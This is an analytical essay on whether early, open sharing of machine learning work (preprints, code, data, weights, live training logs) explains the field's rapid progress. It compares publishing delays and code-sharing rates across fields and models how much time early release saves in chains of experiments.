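# Open publication of machine learning research in progress and its effect on the pace of innovation

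## What is published, when, and what "pace" means

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Many of its researchers post a preprint, a paper no journal has reviewed yet, and release the code, data or trained model with it, often within weeks of the experiment. A few groups let the public watch an experiment while it is running. In many other fields, outsiders wait months or years for a journal article and may never see the data.

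Machine learning has also improved very fast, and some experts think the sharing is the reason. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) attributes the progress to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing in public on a common task with a common score. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, calls the result frictionless reproducibility, meaning that a researcher can start running another team's experiment, modified or not, within minutes of hearing about it. He even says that if deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, had never taken off, the same practices could still have produced many striking improvements.

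Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, traces the link between openness and innovation to work on digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s. He thinks the field gave up its advantage when it turned to "consolidated, closed development" with large language models. Yet in the same post he calls the technology more amazing than he ever imagined, which complicates the view that openness made the field's progress fast.

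### One research iteration

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program from March 2026, reduces a machine learning experiment to its basic parts. It gives an AI agent a small language model and one file of training code to edit. The data and the scoring method are in a separate file that the agent must not change.

Suppose the agent raises the learning rate, the setting that controls how far the model's internal numbers move at each step of training. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor, then measures how many bits the model needs per byte of text it has not trained on. Lower is better. The agent keeps the new learning rate if the score has dropped; otherwise, it restores the old one and tries something else. Trying a change, measuring the result and deciding what to try next make up one research iteration. Karpathy expects about twelve iterations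 an hour, or a hundred overnight.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of this loop to its score, a single number that shows unambiguously whether a change helped. But a faster chip does more training within the fixed limit of five minutes, so, as Karpathy warns, results from different kinds of machine are not comparable. Someone who wants to build on a shared result therefore needs to know the conditions that produced it.

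Iterations on large models are messier, and a change that fails can still be useful. Marin, an open laboratory that began at Stanford in 2024 and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, found this while preparing a model with 535 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a test on a much smaller model, in which the team raised the learning rate only for the embedding, the table that turns pieces of text into numbers. The largest spike in the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each adjustment, rose from about six times the median at the original rate to about sixty times when the rate was 20% higher and about seven hundred times when it was 40% higher. The higher rate was useless, but the test exposed a weakness in a recipe that had looked fine, and the team fixed it by moving the embedding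 to a different optimization method.

### What a group can release

An experiment like this leaves behind more than a result, and each kind of material is good for something different.

| Released material | What another group can do with it |
|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the idea and the reported result, and try to rebuild the method from its description |
| Code | Rerun the experiment, change one line and run it again |
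| Data | Train on the same examples, and look for errors in them |
| Weights (the trained model's parameters) | Use, adapt or probe the finished model without paying to train it |
| Training logs | See when a run went wrong, and compare another run with it step by step |
| Failed runs | Skip a dead end, or retry it with a reason to expect better |
| Plans | Avoid starting the same work, object before the money is gone, and check predictions afterwards |

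People use the word "open" for very different selections from this table. In its retrospective on an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, Marin calls a model "open weights" only if anyone can download it without a restrictive licence, and "open source" only if its training code and data are public too. By that standard, Google's Gemma 3 is open weights only. Recht compares weights on their own to an executable file, which a user can run but no programmer would call open, and he wants the process included too.

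The same retrospective describes a problem that outsiders following the public logs helped with a little. Partway through the run, the loss (the model's prediction error) began to jump. Some outsiders told the team the run was doomed, others were less sure, and some thought the jumps looked acceptable. One tip led the team to skip any suspiciously large update. This and other filters reduced the jumps but did not eliminate them, and after 80,000 steps the run could not be saved in its existing form. The team finally solved the problem by adding QK-Norm, a change to the model's design that earlier reports from Google DeepMind and from the team behind the open model OLMo had recommended.

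A late version of Marin's model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. Marin traced the low score to test questions that had slipped into the training data in an unusual format. A group with access to the weights but not the data would have had little chance of finding the cause.

Plans are the rarest item in the table. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), the laboratory put the architecture, data and predicted loss for the 535-billion-parameter model on a public page, and anyone could follow the run on a dashboard. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the prediction came from runs 300 times smaller. A laboratory that publishes its prediction in advance cannot later switch to an easier target unnoticed.

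### Intermediate and final disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, divide systems of innovation by when they make knowledge available. Under final disclosure, people release results only when the work is complete, while under intermediate disclosure they release partial results, code or failures as they work. Unfinished work also comes in smaller and rougher pieces.

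Patents and journal articles are the standard cases of final disclosure. A patent covers a working invention. Anyone may read the patent, but others generally need a licence to use the invention until the patent expires. A journal article reports a finished study, which others may build on as long as they cite it. Open-source developers instead disclose work in progress, one code contribution, edit or bug report at a time, and others can build on each one immediately.

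A preprint usually reports finished work, so it counts as final disclosure released quickly, while Marin's live training run is intermediate disclosure. Much of the openness people admire in machine learning is of the preprint kind, and evidence about one practice does not automatically apply to the other.

The best-known rule for disclosing research in progress comes from biology. The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, began in the early 1990s. David Haussler, scientific director of the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute, recalls in the institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that before the project, a successful investigator held on to data for as long as possible. That practice could not work for a project spread over many countries and laboratories.

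The rule tightened in steps. In 1991 the project's American funders asked for release within six months. In February 1996 the participants met in Bermuda and agreed on what became the Bermuda Principles. Under the text in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, stretches of assembled sequence should be released "as soon as possible", and some centres would release anything longer than a thousand DNA letters automatically each day. These terms are looser than "release within 24 hours", as people often summarize them. In April 1997 the National Human Genome Research Institute in the United States imposed the 24-hour deadline on its large-scale sequencing grantees for stretches of 2,000 letters or more (NHGRI, 2003).

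*The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data policies, records that besides speed, the participants wanted to stop the large centres from gaining a privileged position in exploiting the sequence. Centres also announced which regions they intended to sequence. At a second meeting in 1997, they limited these claims to one year so that nobody could reserve a region indefinitely without sequencing it. At the same meeting, they asked for finished and unfinished sequence to go into separate databases, so that users could tell how far to trust the data.

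The rule led to disputes over credit. In December 2000 the institute extended it to raw data, which centres had to deposit every week. In return, users had to let the data's producers publish the first whole-genome analysis. By 2002 scientists were arguing over that restriction, and the next year NHGRI proposed to drop it and rely on voluntary courtesy. It admitted that it could not guarantee producers the first publication without restrictions that might hold back other users. It also observed that the producers "typically face relatively little direct competition", which made it easier to ask them to give up the guarantee. Machine learning groups, however, compete directly with each other on public rankings.

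### Three meanings of pace

People who say that machine learning moves fast may mean the speed of release, the volume of results, or the rate of improvement. Speed of release is how soon a new result reaches other researchers. Volume is the number of papers, models or experiments. Rate of improvement is how quickly performance rises or the cost of reaching a given performance falls.

Openness speeds up release almost by definition. Gonzalo Benegas, who works on a DNA model at Open Athena, told Bushwick (2026), in *Meet Our Team*, that his group may be able to spread knowledge faster than academia because peer-reviewed papers are not its main target. The group has worked in public "from day one". Open Athena also says the model competes with one forty times its size after using nearly two thousand times less computation in training. That would be an improvement in the model itself, which faster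 release did not necessarily cause.

Release and volume can also rise without improvement. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists three experiments that added reformatted text in the last phase of training, taken respectively from Wikipedia, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Each has a public discussion page, a public log and the same conclusion: "No major improvement compared to control." Posting thirty more such reports within the hour would raise the first two measures without improving the laboratory's model. Other groups might benefit by not having to try the same experiments, but that would increase the rate of improvement only if they spent the saved time on something that works.

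The same gap appears in a more successful case. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Fewer than 3% of the experiments contributed to that speedup, so the number of experiments is a poor guide to progress.

Donoho says clinical research produces about a million publications a year, and he uses it as an example of a field where private data often keep outsiders from rerunning the work. To him, progress in fields that lack one of his three practices "seems notably slower". This impression is hard to test because medicine and machine learning have no common unit of improvement.

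Even within machine learning, the measured pace depends on the unit chosen. Hall credits one Marin model with a 6.7-fold speedup over the laboratory's earlier recipe in theory and a 3.6-fold speedup on the chips it actually used. Researchers face similar choices when they estimate algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed for a given performance. It is also easy to confuse a laboratory's current level with its rate of improvement. Everything needed to reproduce Marin's Snowball model is public, but Feuer (2026) estimates in *Post-Training in the Open* that it trails the best open-weights models of similar size by nine to fifteen months. That gap reflects the laboratory's level, which depends heavily on its staff and computing budget. The laboratory was clearly still improving, since Snowball, before its final tuning, beat the laboratory's own 32-billion-parameter model with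 a tenth of the computation.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that openness explains the pace of machine learning, in the sense of its rate of improvement, needs five things to be true:

1. Machine learning researchers share their work earlier than researchers in most other fields, and in a form that is easier to reuse.
2. This sharing shortens the research iteration and lets separate groups pool their effort.
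3. The result is more innovation, even after allowing for weaker incentives and a narrower search for solutions.
4. This extra innovation explains the gap between machine learning and fields that publish more slowly.
5. The gains exceed the costs in noise (published results that are wrong, exaggerated or too minor to be worth a reader's time) and in duplicated effort (groups doing the same work without knowing of each other, beyond what deliberate checking needs).

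A sceptic can accept some of these premises and reject others. The third may fail because early sharing could itself slow innovation. A group has less reason to do the work if rivals can copy its results the same day. And once everybody can see the leading approach, more people will refine it and fewer will try something different. Boudreau and Lakhani tested both effects in a field experiment and concluded that intermediate disclosure steers people efficiently towards improving existing solutions but limits experimentation. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a field already has a good approach to improve. Recht's prediction assumes that language models do. He expects that if outsiders had a fully open model as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which does not yet exist, they would learn within months how to train it a thousand times more efficiently.

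The fourth premise is much stronger than the three before it. Openness could help every field that tries it and still account for little of machine learning's lead, if most of that lead comes from cheap experiments, money or computing power. Donoho mentions the billions of dollars that went into deep learning, and argues that other methods would have improved in much the same way with equal investment. He means this as evidence for the importance of shared practices over any particular technique, but it supports investment as the explanation about as well.

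Fifth, released material takes effort to read and keep in order. A script partly generates Marin's list of experiments, and people then tidy it by hand. Several entries have no written conclusion, and one is marked as a loose end that somebody should pursue.

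## How early and how fully machine learning shares its work, compared with other fields

The first premise is that machine learning shares its work earlier than other fields. Whether that is true depends mostly on how finished papers reach readers.

### Three routes from result to reader

A machine learning researcher who finishes a paper will probably post it on arXiv, a free preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. The researcher will probably also put the code on a site such as GitHub and submit the paper to a conference, since the field publishes more at conferences than in journals. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, usually takes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December.

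According to Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, after 2012 it became standard practice for authors at the top AI conferences to post their preprints and code during peer review, so that anyone could see the work within 24 hours. They do not say how many authors do this.

Biologists can also share a paper early by posting it on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, or they can keep it private until a journal publishes it. *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints* (2019) found that, among preprints later published in a journal, the median gap between the two versions was 166 days, or more than five months.

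*Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, a newer paper, covers 329 preprints on medRxiv, a similar server for medical research. Within a year, 161 had appeared in a journal, after a median of 5.3 months, or 7.0 months for those not about COVID-19. Since these medians leave out every paper that took more than a year, the typical wait was probably longer.

Economists post a full draft, called a working paper, on a public website and then enter a review that can take years. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2021) note in *Publishing Economics* that most articles in the leading journals were available as working papers long before publication. They doubt that this makes up for the slow journals, because other scholars give unreviewed papers less weight and there are too many to keep up with. Still, economists can read each other's results early, as can high-energy physicists,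 who have long exchanged preprints. Both fields therefore help test whether sharing papers early is enough to make a field move fast.

### Journal delays by field

Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, made the broadest comparison of journals. They compared the submission, acceptance and publication dates of 2,700 articles, the last 20 of 2012 from each of 135 journals. Hadavand and his co-authors looked only at leading journals but have newer data. The table gives mean delays in months.

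| Journals | Submission to acceptance | Submission to publication | Source and date of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 8.9 | Björk and Solomon, 2012 |
| Biomedicine | 4.7 | 9.5 | Björk and Solomon, 2012 |
| Physics | 5.2 | 10.9 | Björk and Solomon, 2012 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 13.3 | Björk and Solomon, 2012 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 17.7 | Björk and Solomon, 2012 |
| *Nature* and *PNAS* (general science) | 7.2 | 9.4 | Hadavand and colleagues, 2020 |
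| Three leading journals in political science and psychology | 14.4 | 23.0 | Hadavand and colleagues, 2020 |
| Five leading economics journals | 26.4 | 34.3 | Hadavand and colleagues, 2020 |

Björk and Solomon have no separate group for computer science. Their figures are also old, but there is little sign that journals have become faster since. At the economics journals, the mean time to acceptance was 24.7 months for articles from 2012 and 2013 and slightly longer in 2020. At *Nature* and *PNAS*, it rose from 5.8 months to 7.2 over the same period.

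The field matters less to the delay than the table suggests. It accounts for 12% of the variation in review time in Björk and Solomon's sample, while differences between articles in the same journal account for 56%. Authors can also cause much of the delay. Hadavand and his co-authors had complete records from three of the economics journals. In the slowest tenth of papers, authors spent 26 months on revisions, while editors and referees took 18.

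Himmelstein's *The history of publishing delays* covers a much larger sample from biomedicine, using the dates of 3.3 million articles up to the end of 2015 in PubMed, the field's main literature database. The median time from submission to acceptance had stayed near 100 days since 1981, and online publication took about another 25 days in the later years. This is far less than Björk and Solomon's mean of nine and a half months, partly because a few very slow papers pull up a mean but not a median, and partly because Björk and Solomon usually counted to the date of the journal issue.

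Himmelstein thinks his own figure is too low, because some journals count from the date they receive the revised version, and others reject a paper and invite the authors to resubmit it as new. The figure also leaves out any time the paper spent at journals that rejected it.

NeurIPS takes four months to decide on a submission, about as long as a biomedical journal. Machine learning researchers gain time by letting people read their papers before review ends, and a biologist who posts a preprint gains the same time.

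All these figures measure delay from the date the authors submit or post the paper. Premise 1 is about the time between an experiment and its first public report, and the figures leave out the months an author may spend on a result before showing it to anyone. Machine learning is plausibly quicker at this stage, since its experiments can be short and its conference deadlines force people to finish, but the delay figures cannot confirm it.

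### Code, data and weights

The other half of premise 1, that the work is easier to reuse, depends heavily on the code and data that come with the paper. Two large counts from 2026 seem to give conflicting figures for how often papers include them.

For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 at five AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS). Among the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

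Most of the change was in code. The share of papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, while the share with open data was already 68% in 2014 and reached 91%. A paper also counts as having open data if it uses a well-known public dataset. Many of these authors may therefore have released no data of their own, though a public dataset is just as good for someone who wants to rerun the experiment.

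The habit of sharing seems to have spread without much pressure from the conferences. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019, and most of the others followed. Coakley and colleagues tracked seven kinds of documentation at each of the five conferences. Only 15 of the 35 trends were steeper after the conference introduced its checklist or, at ICLR, an optional statement, which is about as many as one would expect by chance.

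They also estimate that the share of papers an independent team could reproduce, in the sense of reaching the same conclusions from the authors' documentation, rose from 28% to 64%. This is a much weaker number. Nobody reran thousands of experiments. Coakley and colleagues took two success rates from an earlier replication study, which had reproduced 6 of 7 papers with code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 papers with data only (33%). They then multiplied each rate by the share of papers of that kind. For 2024 the sum is:

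64% × 0.86 + 27% × 0.33 ≈ 64%

The estimate rests on 22 papers. The first group has only seven, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 49% to 97%. The second rate, for papers that share only data, is also doubtful. Coakley and colleagues mention that the researcher Edward Raff reproduced 63% of 255 papers by writing the code himself from the papers' descriptions. If his rate held for papers that share only data, the estimate would have risen much less, from about 46% to about 72%. The estimate also counts no papers on private data as reproducible, although some presumably are. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain, and it is better to rely on their counts of code and data.

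The second, stricter count is by Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, who reported in *Position* (September 2026) on 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. A language model picked the link in each paper most likely to lead to its code. The researchers tried to download the repository (the online folder that holds the code), and the model inspected its contents. They conclude that code sharing fell at all five conferences in 2025.

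Their yearly counts are more mixed. The table totals them for the four annual conferences, as shares of the papers the researchers could download.

| What the paper's link led to | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repository that downloads | 47% | 61% | 59% |
| Training or test code | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| Training code | 37% | 45% | 40% |
| Trained weights | 17% | 22% | 20% |

The share of papers with any code hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, and rose slightly at ICML, but the share with training code clearly fell. Training code matters most to anyone who wants to change a method and try again, because test code only lets people check the finished model.

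However, one of the 2025 NeurIPS counts looks wrong. It lists 2,608 papers with training or test code, but the separate counts are only 1,927 with training code and 2,079 with test code, so an unusually large number of repositories would have to hold one kind without the other. If the overlap was like that at ICLR and ICML in the same year, the NeurIPS total would be about 2,200, and the combined share for the four conferences would have fallen to about 46%. Hicsonmez and colleagues would then be closer to right about a general decline.

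Broken links are another source of uncertainty. At NeurIPS, the number of repositories that failed to download rose from 858 in 2024 to 2,067 in 2025. Some of the 2025 failures were probably links to something other than code, since the model identified a code link in 5,066 of that year's 5,287 papers, a suspiciously high share.

Differences in period and method help explain why the two counts disagree. Coakley and colleagues' data end in 2024, so they could not have shown a fall in 2025. For 2024, they find code for 69% of papers, while Hicsonmez and his co-authors find it for 49%. Coakley and colleagues accept any link to code, working or not, and exclude theoretical papers, whereas Hicsonmez and his co-authors include theoretical papers and require actual files. Requiring files makes a large difference, because about a fifth of the repositories they downloaded for 2024 held neither training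 nor test code. Some repositories have been marked "code coming soon" for more than a year.

The samples also differ, with only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in both. Hicsonmez and his co-authors cite a third count, which included only links in abstracts and found code links in 20% of papers at those three conferences in 2024. Anyone who quotes a rate of code sharing should therefore say what counts as sharing. The stricter figure is the better guide to what others can reuse. By that measure, about half the papers at the main conferences come with code, and the rapid growth of earlier years has stopped.

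Even this figure may overstate how fully the field as a whole shares its work, because papers at leading conferences are a select group and neither team of researchers ran the code. In Coakley and colleagues' data, papers with a company author documented the work about as fully as purely academic ones, but a count of publications cannot include research that companies do not publish.

Hicsonmez and colleagues report that papers with code also have more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it, but point out that this is only a correlation. Researchers may cite these papers more because they can run the methods and build on them. But authors who believe in a method also have more reason to release it, well-staffed groups have more time to tidy their code and probably attract more readers anyway, and theoretical papers may have less code and a smaller audience. Separating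 these explanations would require comparing papers of similar quality that differ in access to the code for some unrelated reason.

### Citation speed and the age of cited work

If other researchers use early releases, citations should arrive sooner. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, studied nearly 117,000 AI preprints on arXiv. On average, preprints from 2000 to 2007 received their first citation after about a year and a half, and those from 2008 to 2013 after about a year. For preprints from 2019, the average was about six weeks (0.12 years) if the paper had not yet appeared in a journal or conference and about eleven weeks (0.22 years) if it had.

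The last figure is misleading. Tang and colleagues collected their data in February 2020, when preprints from the previous December had been public for only about two months. The average could include only preprints that had already been cited, so the wait was necessarily short. The same method would have produced a short wait in almost any field. The fall from a year and a half to a year is more believable, because those preprints had at least six years to collect a citation.

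Li and colleagues measured how long papers at 13 AI conferences took to collect 25 citations, counting only papers that reached that number. The average fell from about 1,150 days to about 700 between 2000 and 2024. The newest papers raise the same problem as in Tang's data, but the steepest fall came between 2010 and 2019, and most of that period is long enough ago for the figures to be reliable. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to preprints and shared code. Another likely cause is the field's enormous growth, since having many more later papers that might cite each one would bring 25 citations sooner even if researchers read new work no faster.

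Neither of these studies covers fields outside AI, but the age of cited work can be compared across fields. By this measure, machine learning is close to several others. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, sampled papers from OpenAlex, a database of about 240 million papers. The average age of cited work was 9.6 years in machine learning, 9.5 in medicine, 10.0 in chemistry, 10.1 in biology, 10.4 in economics and 14.9 in history. The similar figures for machine learning and medicine suggest that citing recent work is not a reliable sign of a fast field.

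These averages cover several decades, though, so they don't show a recent change. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022 in 15 subject categories. Over that period, the mean age of cited work fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and from 10.9 to 6.2 in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. It rose from 10.3 to 13.7 years in a branch of particle physics and from 14.9 to 17.2 in a branch of mathematics. Papers on computer networking cited more recent work than machine learning papers did, with a mean age of 6.8 years in 2022, and their references were already much younger than machine learning's in 2013.

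Interpretations of the trend differ. Wahle and colleagues warn that researchers who do not read older papers may reinvent what is in them. Nguyen and Eger consider citing mostly recent work natural in a field where new knowledge soon replaces old.

A third explanation, which depends on neither speed nor forgetting, is the field's growth. The number of machine learning papers in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about twentyfold in nine years, doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, about half of all papers in the field are less than two or three years old, so researchers who picked their references at random would cite mostly recent work.

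Wahle and colleagues tried to correct for growth by dividing the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and still found a decline. But this logarithm rises as the field grows, so dividing by it lowers the adjusted age further instead of removing the effect of growth.

So the age of references cannot show whether machine learning is advancing quickly or its researchers are neglecting older work. Telling the two apart would require checking, case by case, whether the older work that authors leave out has been superseded or just not been read. Wahle and colleagues accept that this takes expert judgement. The field's growth also makes recent references weaker evidence of openness, since any field that grew this quickly would have them.

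### Where the premise holds

The evidence that machine learning shares its work earlier and more fully than other fields is strongest for papers and code. Machine learning papers usually reach readers months earlier than biology or chemistry papers whose authors wait for journal publication. That lead shrinks or disappears when biologists and chemists post preprints, and machine learning may have no lead over economics, where researchers release working papers before journal publication.

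Machine learning is probably well ahead of most fields in sharing code, since half of its leading papers include some. This is a judgement, because neither of the 2026 counts covers any other discipline, and Coakley and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

Machine learning has an advantage in sharing data because so many groups use the same public datasets, but it has no general rule for releasing new data comparable to the 24-hour deadline in genome sequencing. Researchers share model weights less often than code or data, and about one conference paper in five provides them.

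There are no comparable counts for training logs, failed runs and plans, so the evidence for early sharing is mostly about finished papers. Preprint revisions are the closest these figures come to measuring how much work is shared in progress. Tang and colleagues report that about a third of AI preprints from 2019 were updated at least twice, and that those revised at all had a new version about every 41 days. Readers can use these revisions to follow how a paper improves, but they can rarely see the experiment while it is under way.

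## How shared data, code and scores shorten the research cycle

Early release speeds up a field only if other groups can use what they receive. Premise 2 depends on their being able to, and Donoho gives the fullest argument that they can.

### Donoho's three practices

Suppose one team announces a better program for recognizing objects in photographs, and a second team wants to improve on it. If the second team has the same photographs, it can rule out that the first used easier ones. If it has the code, it can repeat the result and then change one part. If both teams use the same score, everyone can see whether the change helped. Donoho credits these three practices for the field's progress. He calls a public contest on a common score a challenge.

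He works out what each practice contributes by looking at research that lacks it.

| Missing practice | What goes wrong | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Nobody has defined a task, so there is no agreed way to tell which work is better | Exploratory analysis, in which researchers publish data and scripts along with whatever patterns they noticed |
| Code sharing | Competitors see who is ahead but cannot build on the winning method | The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to improve film recommendations |
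| Data sharing | Outsiders cannot run the method on the same cases | Clinical research on private patient records |

Donoho was surprised by the importance of challenges, in which research groups compete for the best score. Researchers had been working on sharing data and code for decades. In 1990, for instance, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout set out to let anyone reproduce his group's results from a CD-ROM. Donoho came to think, against his inclinations, that sharing was not enough, because a researcher can share everything and still have nobody who cares to build on it. A single score gives people a reason to rerun each other's work. When many groups want to raise the same score, they respond to each new top result by searching the winner's code for further gains.

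Shared code also saves time that researchers used to lose because they weren't sure they could reproduce a result. Under the older standard, a paper came with some of the code and data, and readers had to reconstruct the rest despite undocumented steps and unreported decisions. Donoho recalls that success was always uncertain, and that experienced researchers therefore distrusted most results from other groups.

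He supports all these claims with examples and does not measure any effect. He thinks AI could not have advanced so far in a decade without the three practices, because fewer people would have contributed and they would have been less sure what each other's results meant, but he does not estimate how much slower progress would have been.

One of Donoho's examples is Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells. A biologist he worked with at first wondered whether to trust it, but a few meetings later told him that no one would take their data seriously without it. Donoho studied several competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to reuse, "almost divorced from other considerations". This is good evidence that easy reuse speeds up adoption, but it doesn't show whether biologists made discoveries any faster.

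### From government contests to language model benchmarks

The challenge method is older than easy code sharing. In the late 1950s, Bill Highleyman shared a dataset he had collected, and some recipients were in effect competing, although nobody had formalized the idea. Benchmarks saw some use in the 1960s, fell out of use in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s, according to Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

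*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) describes early AI as a field with several rival approaches, no shared standard for choosing between them, and repeated cycles of hype and disappointment. Government money was behind much of the revival that followed. From about 1987 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, steered the field towards measurable progress on well-defined tasks. Under what became the Common Task Framework, every team worked from the same data, the organizers held back a test set, and a program scored the entries.

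DARPA paid for contests in speech processing, face recognition and other fields. Much of the money went to NIST, the US standards institute, to collect data and run the contests, and winners sometimes received further contracts. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, count TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, among the oldest benchmark datasets. According to Donoho, the linguist Mark Liberman observed that competitors in the earliest contests eagerly kept changing their models and submitting new answers. People at the time understood that performance was improving much faster than before.

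Some of DARPA's contests let competitors keep their methods secret. Donoho regrets this, but it also poses a problem for his theory. If performance rose quickly even where rivals could see only each other's scores, then shared data and a public score may account for much of the gain without shared code. Comparing the open contests with the secret ones would help settle the question, but Donoho does not do this.

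The best-known contest of the next generation used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won it, and researchers and companies turned to deep learning. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), Recht says the ImageNet contest is the reason the field uses neural networks today, though he jokes about giving a single cause.

A benchmark with a smaller dataset, such as CIFAR-10, can shorten each iteration. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, so experiments on it take little compute. Hardt describes how researchers tried out designs on CIFAR-10 and moved the promising ones up to ImageNet. This saves effort only if designs that do well on tiny pictures also do well on larger ones. Researchers later confirmed that popular models rank in largely the same order on both datasets, even though their accuracy differs.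 They also built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as they could manage. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

Those checks matter for premise 2 because a group that adopts the top method from somebody else's leaderboard is assuming that the method will also be better on its own problem. In image recognition, at least, that assumption was usually right.

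Benchmark scores are a worse guide for comparing language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a model may do well because it has seen similar questions. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from numerous tasks into one ranking, so adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Lotfi and colleagues add that by mid-2026, models had come close to the maximum score on most of the leading benchmarks.

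Researchers still depend on benchmarks. Benchmarking began as a tool for funding decisions and has become what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers largely have to justify a new method by showing that it beats the previous best score.

### How much time early sharing saves

Early release could speed up research by shortening the wait between experiments that build on each other. Suppose each experiment takes two months, needs the result of the one before, and is run by a different group. If the next group can start half a month after the previous experiment ends, each step takes 2.5 months and the chain advances 12 / 2.5 = 4.8 steps a year. If the next group has to wait 12 months for a journal article, each step takes 14 months and the chain advances 12 / 14 ≈ 0.86 steps a year. With early sharing, the chain advances 5.6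 times as fast.

These figures are illustrative, and the assumptions favour openness. Groups also build on their own results, without waiting. If an experiment takes *e* months, others must wait *d* months before they can build on it, and a share *p* of steps need another group's latest result, then the average step takes *e* + *pd* months. The table shows how many steps a chain completes in a year under different assumptions.

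| Assumption | Half-month delay | 12-month delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step needs another group's result | 4.8 | 0.86 | 5.6 |
| Half of the steps do | 5.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| One step in ten does | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Every step does, and there is no code, so rebuilding the method takes 1.5 months | 3.0 | 0.77 | 3.9 |
| Every step does, and an experiment takes 24 months | 0.49 | 0.33 | 1.5 |

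The advantage falls quickly as groups rely more on their own work. Donoho does not estimate *p*, although the size of the effect depends heavily on it. The value of *p* probably varies with the kind of step. A laboratory tuning its own model can go through hundreds of iterations without outside help, whereas a new model design usually comes from outside the laboratory.

Releasing code shortens the step by a larger proportion in a field that has adopted preprints than in one that still waits for journals. With a half-month delay in publication, having the code cuts the step from 4 months to 2.5, or by more than a third. With a 12-month delay, it cuts the step from 15.5 months to 14, or by about a tenth.

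The 1.5 months for rebuilding is a guess, and some attempts fail altogether. The best figures on how often they fail come from outside machine learning. *A tutorial on computationally reproducible research* describes an exercise in which 85 teams tried to reproduce the same study. Teams with the original code exactly matched the published numbers 77% of the time, compared with 48% for teams without it. So having the code helped a great deal but did not guarantee an exact match.

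Long experiments also shrink the advantage, because the wait for publication is then a small part of the cycle. Donoho's example of the COVID-19 vaccines illustrates this. Virologists published the virus's genetic sequence in mid-January 2020, and others had vaccine candidates very soon afterwards, but mass vaccination still took about a year. Donoho attributes the remaining delay to politics, regulation, manufacturing and public outreach, none of which a shared sequence could speed up much.

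A 12-month delay is also a pessimistic assumption for slower fields. The median gap between bioRxiv preprints and their journal versions is about five and a half months. With that delay, the chain in the first row would advance 1.6 times a year, and the early-sharing field would be three times as fast instead of 5.6 times.

### Recht's comparison with distributed optimization

Recht agrees with Donoho that the three practices drive the field, and he has tried to explain why they work. He compares them to distributed optimization, in which many processors search for the best solution to one problem and exchange what they find. His commentary on Donoho's paper, quoted by Lotfi and colleagues, describes machine learning as a "massively parallel genetic algorithm". A genetic algorithm makes many variants of a solution, keeps the ones that score best and varies those again. In machine learning,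 research groups make the variants, benchmark scores determine which are kept, and shared code lets every group start the next round from the winner. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, works almost literally this way.

The comparison helps separate two benefits that the chain calculation combines. Suppose 3% of changes help, roughly the rate Karpathy's agent achieved. A group that runs one two-month experiment at a time will find an improvement about every five and a half years. Twenty groups that try different changes and share the results will together find one every three or four months.

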